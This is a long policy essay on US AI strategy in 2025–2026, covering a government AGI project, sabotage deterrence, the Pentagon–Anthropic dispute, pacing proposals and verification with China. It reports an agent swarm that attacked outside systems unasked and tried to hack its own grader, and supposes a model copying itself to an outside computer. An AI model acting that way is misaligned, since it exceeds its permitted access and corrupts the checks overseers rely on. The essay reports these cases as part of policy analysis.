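Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take shares in AI companies, and Trump was also considering public stakes. David Sacks called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

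### From "Situational Awareness" to the Genesis Mission

"Situational Awareness", a series of essays Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, makes the best-known case for a national project. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and predicted that officials would by then be asking whether they needed a government programme to build it. He argued that a start-up could not keep superintelligence safe from Chinese spies, and that its chief executive should not decide how to use it.

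He imagined AI companies, cloud providers and the government forming a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, rather than the government seizing the labs. The main researchers would move into a secure building. The venture would formally be a partnership, but he expected the national security agencies to be in charge. A company that Washington considered essential to the country's survival would also find it hard to decline.

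In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Aschenbrenner also proposed that America offer China and other adversaries a deal once it was clear that America would win. America would leave their governments alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and in return they would accept limits on building their own.

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). Despite the name, the plan was a partnership with private companies, with some compulsion. Congress would let the government sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies the highest priority rating for military orders. Suppliers must fill orders with that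 rating before others.

The recommendation assumed that China was also racing to build AGI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the report gave very little evidence for this. He also found technical mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. The wrong name matters less than the missing evidence, which is a serious problem because China's published plans hardly mention AGI. The chance that China will start racing later would justify preparing to respond, but the Commission asked America to race immediately.

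A year later, on 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project. The order tells the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, its laboratories and the government's large scientific datasets into one system. Researchers will use the system to train AI models for science and to have AI systems propose and test hypotheses. The department had to choose at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials, and show within 270 days that the system could work on one of them.

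The Genesis Mission is a public science project meant to speed up research, not to build AGI, and it leaves the AI companies in private hands. It is also partly a partnership, since many of those companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed agreements to help. Safety advocates and hawks can both support it without settling their disagreements about AGI, which may be why they have argued so little about it.

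### The sabotage objection

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", which opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. All three were concerned about China. Schmidt's think tank wanted America to win the AGI competition, and Wang ran Scale AI, which sold data and software to AI developers and the military. Hendrycks leads the Center for AI Safety.

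They thought China would attack the project before it succeeded. China would know about a serious attempt at superintelligence because it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph, and many researchers, whom spies can approach or blackmail. The paper says that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as "the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs", a line that Amadori and colleagues quote. A government that believed this about America would have good reason to wreck the project while it still could, even at the risk of war.

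From this, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang developed a theory of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes it as an adaptation of mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because it would destroy both. Under MAIM, each country knows that its rivals will sabotage any attempt it makes to build superintelligence alone, so none tries.

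The sabotage would come in stages. A country would first spy on its rival's project. If it saw something alarming, it could secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this standoff already existed to some extent. To make it more stable, they wanted governments to tell each other what they would do at each stage, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Their strategy also called for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making America more competitive, so they weren't asking the country to stop developing AI.

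The main criticism is that rivals may not be able to see what they are supposed to deter. A country can detect an incoming nuclear missile, but the decisive step towards superintelligence might be a new training method inside a data centre that looks the same as before. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that even researchers' measurements of its abilities are often wrong. A government would therefore risk acting too late if it waited for clear evidence, or starting a war over a harmless AI system if it didn't.

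Sabotage may also not delay a project for long. Suppose, using invented numbers, that bombing a data centre delays America by six months, and that Chinese analysts think superintelligence will arrive some time in the next two years. China would need four successful attacks in a row to cover the whole period, whereas nuclear deterrence never required either side to keep attacking the other in peacetime. By the second attack, America would probably have copied its weights to other sites, moved some of its chips underground and struck back.

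A supporter of MAIM can reply that uncertainty also deters, because an American president who isn't sure what would provoke Beijing may avoid anything that might. That is possible, but it requires leaders on both sides to be cautious, and a leader who believes that the first country to get superintelligence will dominate the world has a strong reason to gamble.

The sabotage objection depends less on MAIM than it appears to. Even without a stable system of deterrence, China could decide, just once, that it must stop an American project. But the objection also applies to private labs, since a superintelligence built by OpenAI would frighten Beijing about as much as one built by the Army. A government project adds to the risk mainly by making its purpose public and by gathering the best researchers and chips in fewer places, where an attacker can hit them together.

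### Whether one project would be safer

Some safety advocates favour a single project because American AI companies are racing each other as well as China. If the companies merged, they would not have to cut corners to stay ahead of each other. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model, going from five moderately hostile teams to two can lower the chance of disaster from 60% to zero, but only to 50% if the merger also doubles the hostility between the remaining teams. Calling the project a "Manhattan Project" seems likely to increase hostility.

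A government could also protect a model's weights better than a start-up can. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the security consultancy Gladstone AI, says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Outsiders can't check this claim, but few people in either camp think the companies could keep out a determined foreign government.

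However, Soviet spies got inside the original Manhattan Project despite armed guards and censored letters, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that an AI project's key ideas would leak even with security like that at Los Alamos and rivals would stay close behind, so a project that left its safety work until the end would have very little time to do it. Model weights may be easier to guard than ideas, because a spy can't memorize hundreds of billions of numbers.

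A government project appeals to safety advocates most because it would have the power to stop development. If OpenAI halts a training run because its model has started deceiving its testers, Google and Anthropic can carry on. The director of a single American project could halt all the work with one order. Sam Altman has said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, though he also said he didn't know what would happen.

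A hawk and a safety advocate can support the same government AGI project for different reasons. Both believe that superintelligence is coming soon and that the labs' security is poor. The hawk wants to pool America's chips and shut out Chinese spies, while the safety advocate wants fewer developers racing to build AGI and someone with the power to stop them. Some advocates also expect the government to take control eventually whether or not they support it, and would rather help write the rules than object to them later.

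China hawks and AI safety advocates would probably disagree the first time someone wanted to halt the project. For example, the project's best model might try to copy itself to an outside computer, and the engineers might want six months to find out why. If China were four months behind, a director who took the job to beat China would have every reason to ask them for a quicker answer.

Other safety advocates think a single project would be dangerous even if it worked. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued in 2024 that merging the West's AGI projects would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. A company that builds superintelligence still has to deal with competitors, courts and a government with police. If the government builds it, those checks are weaker, and whoever controls the project might no longer need soldiers and officials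 who could refuse an illegal order.

Secrecy makes this harder to prevent. Hatz cites Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied early attempts to control nuclear weapons and concluded that secrecy can badly damage both an organisation's decisions and the trust it needs to cooperate with others. A secret project would have fewer outside researchers to point out that its safety plan didn't work. Its staff would also risk prison if they told the public.

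If Chinese leaders aren't yet racing to AGI, an American crash programme to get there first could persuade them to start. Aschenbrenner's promise of a generous deal after victory might not reassure them. In 1946 America proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take control of dangerous nuclear activities. As Hatz explains, one study found that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. Aschenbrenner's offer would be harder to accept, because America would already have won the race.

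The case for a project therefore depends heavily on how the people in charge would behave. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave some indication of this in 2026.

### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for military customers than for the public. They allowed uses such as offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude or enforce the limits technically, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions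 for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but said that today's AI was too unreliable to run them.

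Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei said the threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

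Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

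The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a security risk in early March, under two different laws, but it doesn't seem to have been very worried about the company. The day after Hegseth signed the papers, his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a revised contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." By mid-April, according to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

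### How the courts have ruled

Anthropic sued under both laws and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but Lin found that the company could not access a model once the military had installed it. She also said the Pentagon was free to buy its AI elsewhere.

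A week later, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. The second designation was still in force, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

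Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not a supplier that openly states its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the defence secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled by mid-November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

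### What the dispute suggests about a project

Hegseth started with a contract, the ordinary tool of a partnership, and moved to threats when Anthropic wouldn't sign, though he never took over the company or used the Defense Production Act to direct it. This suggests that a partnership can quickly turn into compulsory direction when the government is a large enough customer. Anthropic could refuse because most of its customers were outside the government. A lab inside a national project, with the government paying for its chips and guarding its building, would find it much harder to refuse.

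What the government demanded should also worry safety advocates. They hope a government project would add caution, but here the government wanted to remove limits that the company wanted. The appeals court majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Safety advocates want models that refuse dangerous orders and developers who can intervene, but on the majority's reading, a developer's ability to build in such limits can count as a security risk.

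This is only one case, and it concerned how the military could use a finished model, so it doesn't show that officials would be reckless about training a more powerful one. In June the same administration forced Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable because it feared hackers might misuse them, so it is willing to stop a model when it sees a danger. But that danger came from outsiders, and the director of a government project would need to worry about danger from the model itself.

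The Pentagon also had a reasonable principle on its side. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and it's uncomfortable for a private firm to decide what an army may lawfully do. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses. Many safety advocates would accept that as a reason for the Pentagon to find another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. But it is a much weaker reason to try to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

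Not all China hawks sided with Hegseth. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from a group that included Michael Sobolik, a prominent hawk at the Hudson Institute, and Saif Khan, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration. The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation also signed it. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another.

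## Pausing or prohibiting superintelligence

Some safety advocates want to slow or stop AI development without putting the government in charge of it.

A pause is a temporary stop to frontier AI development, pacing is a deliberate slowing of it, and a prohibition is a ban that lasts until stated conditions are met. A company can pause or slow down on its own, a country can require all its companies to do so by law, and several countries can agree to do so together. A prohibition on superintelligence makes little sense unless it binds everyone, because one developer who ignored it could build what the others had given up.

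The best-known early proposal was a March 2023 open letter that called on every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading labs paused, and for the next three years most politicians treated the idea as fringe.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, organised their one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Under the statement, the ban would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it.

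Tens of thousands of people signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names some of the first signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore. Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Future of Life Institute's list of signatories includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist in Beijing.

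Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck were the most surprising signatories. Dastin (2025) wrote for Reuters that Bannon's support might reflect growing unease about AI on the populist right, when people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential jobs in the Trump administration. Bannon is also fiercely hostile to Beijing, so his signature shows that someone can want to defeat China without wanting America to build superintelligence first. But the prominent signatories don't include the security hawks who lead the fight over chips, such as David Feith and Brian Mast.

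The Statement is short enough for people with very different politics to sign, but it leaves hard questions unanswered. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how many dissenting scientists would be enough to keep the ban in place. It's also unclear which countries' publics have to consent. An American poll can't show what Chinese citizens want, and the Chinese government is unlikely to ask them.

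The Statement also does not explain how a developer would know it was about to break the ban, since developers can only measure a model's abilities after training it. Governments would probably have to ban training runs above a certain size and set the limit low enough to leave a margin for error. Draft treaties have since proposed such details.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures, like those other dangerous technologies need. That describes the first condition fairly, but not the second, which would let the public refuse even a superintelligence that scientists considered safe.

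The institute also published a poll of Americans in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't quite support this, since a person can dislike the lack of regulation and still want America to build superintelligence first. But the 64% figure is direct evidence of public support for the Statement's main demand, even though a group campaigning for a ban released the poll.

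### A resignation and an essay

For almost a year, the Statement had little visible effect on the companies. Then, on 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" in posts that Mok (2026) reproduces in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. The first post got 172 million views.

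Coxon also wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that this was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Such percentages are personal guesses, as Mok points out, but it is still remarkable for a senior employee to publish them about his own company's product.

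Four days later, Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei's other reason was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in August. A swarm of the company's AI agents had attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading its performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions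 of dollars of damage. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

Amodei had thought in 2023 that a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people very well. He wrote that studying them to learn about the dangers of later models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in interesting ways, so researchers can learn from them. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

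This argument is a better case for slowing down than for stopping. If safety researchers needed more capable models in 2023 to learn anything useful, they may need more capable ones again after studying today's. A supporter of the Statement can reply that it would leave developers free to build any model short of superintelligence. But researchers might learn the most from the last steps before superintelligence, which would also be the most dangerous.

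Amodei proposed three steps, which he said needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises and they report incidents. They also examine how it trains models, as well as the finished models. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way.
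2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can check that everyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. It couldn't take the second alone. Even a willing group of companies might need the government's help, because competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law.

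### How the industry and Washington replied

The other companies' leaders replied within hours. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become part of SpaceX, wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and the company postponed its plans to go public that year, saying it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said "the details need working through". He also pointed to his company's proposal for an industry body to set standards for frontier AI.

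Mok thought the replies came so fast that they almost seemed coordinated, and suspected that money and politics mattered as well as safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the AI companies regulate themselves. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was about to sell its shares.

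A leading company can gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current place. But if that were all Amodei's plan did, OpenAI and xAI should have objected to it. Their agreement is limited evidence that the fear was real, since a sentence on social media didn't commit them to anything.

Washington was much less receptive. House Speaker Mike Johnson refused to support a moratorium on AI development, and President Trump rejected the idea of putting "brakes" on it. It didn't help that the proposal came from Amodei. The administration had spent much of the year fighting Anthropic over military contracts, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes him as a "MAGA bogeyman".

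Trump instead offered the companies a one-page accord, which he signed at the White House on 29 September with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. He called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

Each company promised four layers of control, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports.

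The promise about unintended hacking was a direct response to the kind of incident that had alarmed Amodei. The outside evaluators also resemble his first step, although visiting auditors are a weaker check than auditors who work on site every day. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a company that breaks a moral promise pays no fine. The accord refers only vaguely to possible future laws.

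Amodei, who had proposed the slowdown, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who had spent years opposing AI regulation, treated it as the end of the matter, according to Basu, and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Both men endorsed the accord mainly because it didn't settle the question that divided them.

### What Anthropic did and proposed in November

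On 30 November Amodei published a sequel. He announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next generation of models in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also held back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

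Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. This directly targets recursive self-improvement by giving people time to examine each model before it helps build the next.

The sequel sketches a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. A company would have to assess the risks every time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The legal waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's own, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, which cites Reuters.

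Such a wait would delay a company's progress by less than the length of the wait. If a company trained a better model every four months, a 90-day wait would keep its AI research on the previous model for about three-quarters of the time. The research would continue, losing only the extra help the newer model would have given. That loss is small while people do most of the work and grows as AI takes over, so the rule would slow companies most when recursive self-improvement was fastest.

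Anthropic is still far from asking for a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and thinks it can be built safely. He says the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Slowing down didn't hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. Politically, the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) in the conservative magazine National Review. A day before the sequel appeared, Google DeepMind had attributed its latest model's gains to the use of AI to improve AI, so at least one rival was benefiting from the process that Amodei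 wanted to limit.

### Whether slowing down hands China the lead

Hawks can use the race argument against any slowdown, but its force depends on who slows down and by how much.

The argument that a pause would shrink America's lead over China has little force against a pause by a single company. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stops for six weeks while OpenAI and Google carry on, the best American model will still be about as far ahead of the best Chinese one. The delay is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, and Amodei calls it "very substantial" because its American competitors are so close. But it does little to reduce the danger from those competitors' models, which is why Amodei wants a law.

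The objection is strongest against a pause that binds every American company and nobody else. A six-month pause could use up most or all of an American lead of four to eight months. If Chinese developers then reached superintelligence first and took fewer precautions, the pause would have made both a Chinese victory and a catastrophe more likely. Many safety advocates oppose a long unilateral pause for this reason.

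Hawks can overstate how quickly China would catch up if the US paused. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Chinese labs are short of computing power and money. They would also have no new American models to imitate. A pause of a few weeks to investigate an alarming incident wouldn't give China the lead, though an open-ended one might.

Some people think even a short delay is too risky because recursive self-improvement would make a lead much more valuable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* predicts that such self-improvement will shorten the timeline of innovation from months to seconds, and includes a section on why the race can't slow down. The prediction is hard to believe literally, since training a large model still occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. If something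 like it is true, a country that stops at the wrong moment could fall too far behind to catch up. But engineers would also have almost no time to notice that a model was misaligned before it had helped build several more. The article warns that people may be unable to understand how such systems work or communicate, which is a strong reason to slow down.

A slowdown that keeps the United States ahead is harder for hawks to dismiss. Amodei says it would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing that lead. Whether he is right depends partly on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress.

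Suppose, using invented numbers, that America is twelve months away from a dangerous level of AI at its current speed, and China is six months behind. If China's speed doesn't depend on America's, American companies can take six extra months before China catches up. But Chinese labs learn from published American research and from distilling American models, so they would slow down too. If half of their progress depends on America's, then halving American speed would reduce Chinese speed by a quarter. Both countries would reach the dangerous level after 24 months, giving safety researchers twelve extra months instead of six.

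In general, the longest America can delay without falling behind is its lead divided by the share of Chinese progress that doesn't depend on America. The table also shows the effect of chip controls that add four months to the lead.

| | China's progress doesn't depend on America's | Half of China's progress depends on America's |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead | 6 months | 12 months |
| Ten-month lead | 10 months | 20 months |

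Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. On these numbers, America could gain a year only if Chinese labs depended heavily on American ones, and it couldn't gain two years even with tighter chip controls. Every figure in the table is also based on America using up its whole lead, which most hawks would refuse to do. Pacing within the lead can therefore probably add several months for safety work, which is less than Amodei wants. To get the rest of the time, he needs his third step, in which China slows down as well.

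The remaining option is a mutual pause. The hawks' original objection to pausing fails here as long as both countries keep their word. Hawks usually reply that China would cheat, which is an argument about whether anyone could verify compliance.

China hawks also argue that America would lose its lead in the ability of its best models even if everyone obeyed a prohibition. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a rule that forbids both countries to go beyond a certain point, which lets the country behind catch up to that point. American companies would reach the limit first and have to wait, and Chinese companies would join them some months later. A rule that told both countries to stop where they are would preserve the gap.

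America would still have more chips, and could therefore run more copies of those models. A hawk who accepted a prohibition would have even more reason to defend chip controls, and would worry about how long the controls could last. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't stop China from building chip factories, so if it lasted ten years, China could use that time to reduce America's advantage in computing power too.

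A safety advocate who expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control may accept a pause or ban, but a hawk who thinks America could control it would see either as giving up the most valuable advantage America could gain over China.

### Joining a slowdown to chip controls

Amodei has tried to satisfy both camps by combining slower domestic development with strict chip export controls. In the sequel, his third step is to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The controls are meant to keep China from taking advantage of the time America spends on safety.

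Anthropic had argued for the second half of this plan in a May 2026 paper that describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because Washington has tightened controls on computing power, disrupted distillation and encouraged democratic countries to adopt AI faster. In the other, China is near the frontier and the two sides are in a close, destabilising race. Adopting AI quickly is compatible with developing it slowly, because hospitals and factories can use existing models while the companies take longer to develop new ones.

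The combination makes sense in theory. It would lengthen America's lead, which Washington could choose to use for safety, and give hawks something in return for accepting rules on American companies.

Some hawks called the plan a gift to China anyway. The second step helps explain why, since it would bind frontier companies in democratic countries while leaving Chinese companies free to go at full speed until the third step succeeded, which it might never do. A waiting period would also slow American companies at once, whereas tighter chip controls take effect gradually, as the chips China already owns wear out or become obsolete. And Congress might pass the limits on American companies but not the chip controls. A hawk could reasonably insist on seeing the controls work before accepting the limits.

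Congress could reduce this risk by putting the controls and the speed limits in one law and delaying the limits until the controls took effect. It could also suspend the limits if a government body such as CAISI found that the American lead had fallen below, say, four months. Safety advocates would have to accept that American companies might speed up at the most dangerous moment, when China was close behind. But this rule would meet the hawks' stated objection, so their response would show whether they mainly fear losing the lead or oppose any limit on American companies.

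Beijing also rejected Amodei's plan, calling it Cold War thinking. Under the plan, democratic countries would set the pace together and then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. They would ask China to slow its own AI while accepting controls meant to keep it behind. Even if China trusted America to keep its side of the bargain, it would end up further behind than if it had refused to slow down. It would gain some protection from an AI catastrophe, but a government that didn't greatly fear one would have little reason to agree.

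Some Western specialists on China share part of this criticism. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's writing on China to religious dogma, with beliefs that go unquestioned and contrary evidence that it won't consider. It points out that the May paper counts a world where China is only level with America as one of "authoritarian AI leadership". This matters for pacing because a company that sees parity with China as a defeat can't slow down very much.

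Amodei's refusal to bargain over export controls also makes his third step harder to achieve. Advanced chips are among the things China most needs and America could most easily offer. A safety advocate might trade some of them for a slowdown that both sides could verify, since the chips would be less dangerous if nobody could use them to build superintelligence. A security hawk would refuse because the chips would still help China's economy and army. By promising to keep the controls, Amodei sides with the hawks on the issue they care about most and gives up what may be the best way to get China to slow down.

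He can answer that the two governments have already cooperated a little while the controls were in place. He praised the White House for agreeing with Beijing, during Xi Jinping's state visit in September, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline doesn't slow either country's AI development or require it to let inspectors into its data centres, and an agreement on pacing would probably have to do both.

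## Whether an AI agreement with China could be verified

A mutual slowdown, such as the pacing Dario Amodei wants or a full ban on superintelligence, works only if each country can tell whether the other is cheating. Arms-control specialists call this kind of checking "verification." Hawks tend to think nobody could verify an AI agreement with China well enough to rely on it. Many safety advocates think governments could start with simple checks now and build better ones within a few years.

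### Why hawks expect an agreement to fail

The most common objection is that Beijing breaks its promises. Harding (2026), an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, advised American officials in *Xi Comes to Washington* to doubt that China would respect any limits on AI that nobody could verify or enforce. Harding pointed to events since Trump visited Beijing in May. China had agreed to buy Boeing aircraft and American crops, but by July the aircraft deal was reportedly falling apart, and China had been slow to buy soybeans.

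A closer test is the promise Xi Jinping and Barack Obama made in September 2015 that neither government would steal companies' secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help its own businesses. They also set up a regular dialogue and a hotline. The next year, the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun in mid-2014, before the pledge. In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two hackers, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long campaign against technology companies and their customers. American officials said the hacking had broken the pledge, and Beijing denied the accusation.

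The 2015 pledge mostly supports Harding's view. It may have helped for a while, but it didn't last, and the public accusation came more than three years later. A country that cheated on an AI agreement for that long could gain a great deal. But the pledge gave neither side any right to inspect anything, so it shows how an unverified promise can fail and is weak evidence about a verified one.

Another objection is that software can't be inspected like missiles. Rendall and colleagues, who aren't hawks, have also made the point that AI is hard to count. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a model's weights fit on a few disks, and anyone who has them can copy them in hours. This is a good argument against an agreement that limits who may possess a finished model, but a weaker one against an agreement that limits training, because training a powerful model takes thousands of chips.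 Cold War treaties also limited whatever was easiest to count. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could see, instead of the number of missiles.

Some hawks suspect that Beijing wants talks to win relief from chip controls. Before the May summit, Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, led a group of 16 senators supporting a resolution about the threat from China. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *ICYMI* (2026) warned that Beijing was seeking looser controls on frontier chips, though the warning was about the summit as a whole, not AI safety talks. Harding, who did write about AI talks, wants Trump to reject any agreement that weakens the controls.

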